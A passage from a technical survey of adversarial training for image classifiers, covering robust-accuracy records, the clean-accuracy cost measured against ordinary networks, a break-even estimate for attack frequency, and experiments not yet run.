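The criticism affects absolute scores more than comparisons between methods trained on the same synthetic images. It is also a reason to read the 75.28% and the 50.49% from the FastAT tables differently, the first as what researchers can reach with all available means and the second as what a training method achieves with 50,000 images and a small network. Testing the large models on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes would help to measure any inflation in their scores.

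Later gains can also come from changes outside the training loop. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the output layer of a robust network with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. On Bartoldson's model, this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. However, the evaluation used only a quarter of the test images, and the new layer's prediction for one image depends on the others in the batch, which makes gradient attacks unreliable. Wang designed an attack to get around this, but the result is not a RobustBench entry and should not count as a new record.

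### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually report clean accuracy but seldom include an ordinary network's score for comparison. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from the leaderboard, measuring each against the best ordinary model on the same data and against an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column includes only exact architecture matches.

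| Threat model | Best model, clean | Best model, AutoAttack | Average loss, best ordinary model | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing models with the same architecture gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since the best ordinary models also have better architectures. The comparison is still imperfect because the ordinary scores come from published sources with different training recipes, and a robust model may have trained on extra data that its ordinary counterpart did not have. In that case, the true loss is larger than the table shows.

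Using only exact matches matters most on CIFAR-100. Including approximate matches raises the average accuracy loss there to 17.5 points, but some of those matches look wrong. For example, the best CIFAR-100 model is compared with an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which the paper lists for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. A similar wide ResNet reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss about 6 points instead of 20.

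Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attacks always fool the ordinary model and every mistake is equally bad. The top CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model on clean images and 75.28 points more accurate on attacked images. It makes fewer mistakes overall if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks, since 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28) = 0.073. For the ResNet-18 with PGD training and weight averaging, compared with an ordinary ResNet-18 at 93.02% clean accuracy, the threshold is about 17%. In many uses, attacks are far rarer than that, so adversarial training is worthwhile only if mistakes under attack are much more harmful than ordinary ones.

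### Comparisons still missing

No study seems to have trained MAT and recent single-step methods side by side. *FastAT Benchmark* includes neither UAT nor MAT and tests only per-input attacks, while the MAT experiments predate FGSM-PGI and LIET. FGSM-PGI, FGSM-UAP and MAT all start their attacks from stored perturbations but share them across images to different degrees. Training all three on the same network and testing each against per-input changes, universal perturbations and patches would show which kinds of robustness come from this sharing.

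Trained attackers and bilevel methods such as BETA and Fast-BAT improved on their baselines by a few points at most, often less than weight averaging adds to PGD training. Comparisons should therefore use weight averaging for both the new method and its baseline. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether a new attack adds robustness or only reduces overfitting that averaging would have reduced.

The missing experiment that would take the most compute is single-step training at large scale. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps throughout, and the FastAT rules exclude synthetic data. By the rough count of units, a single-step attack with the TRADES loss would take eight units per update instead of 26, so the same compute would allow about three times as many updates, or a larger network. In the FastAT tables, the best single-step methods score less than a point below PGD training with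 averaging on CIFAR-10. The extra scale might more than make up that difference, provided that training did not collapse partway through.
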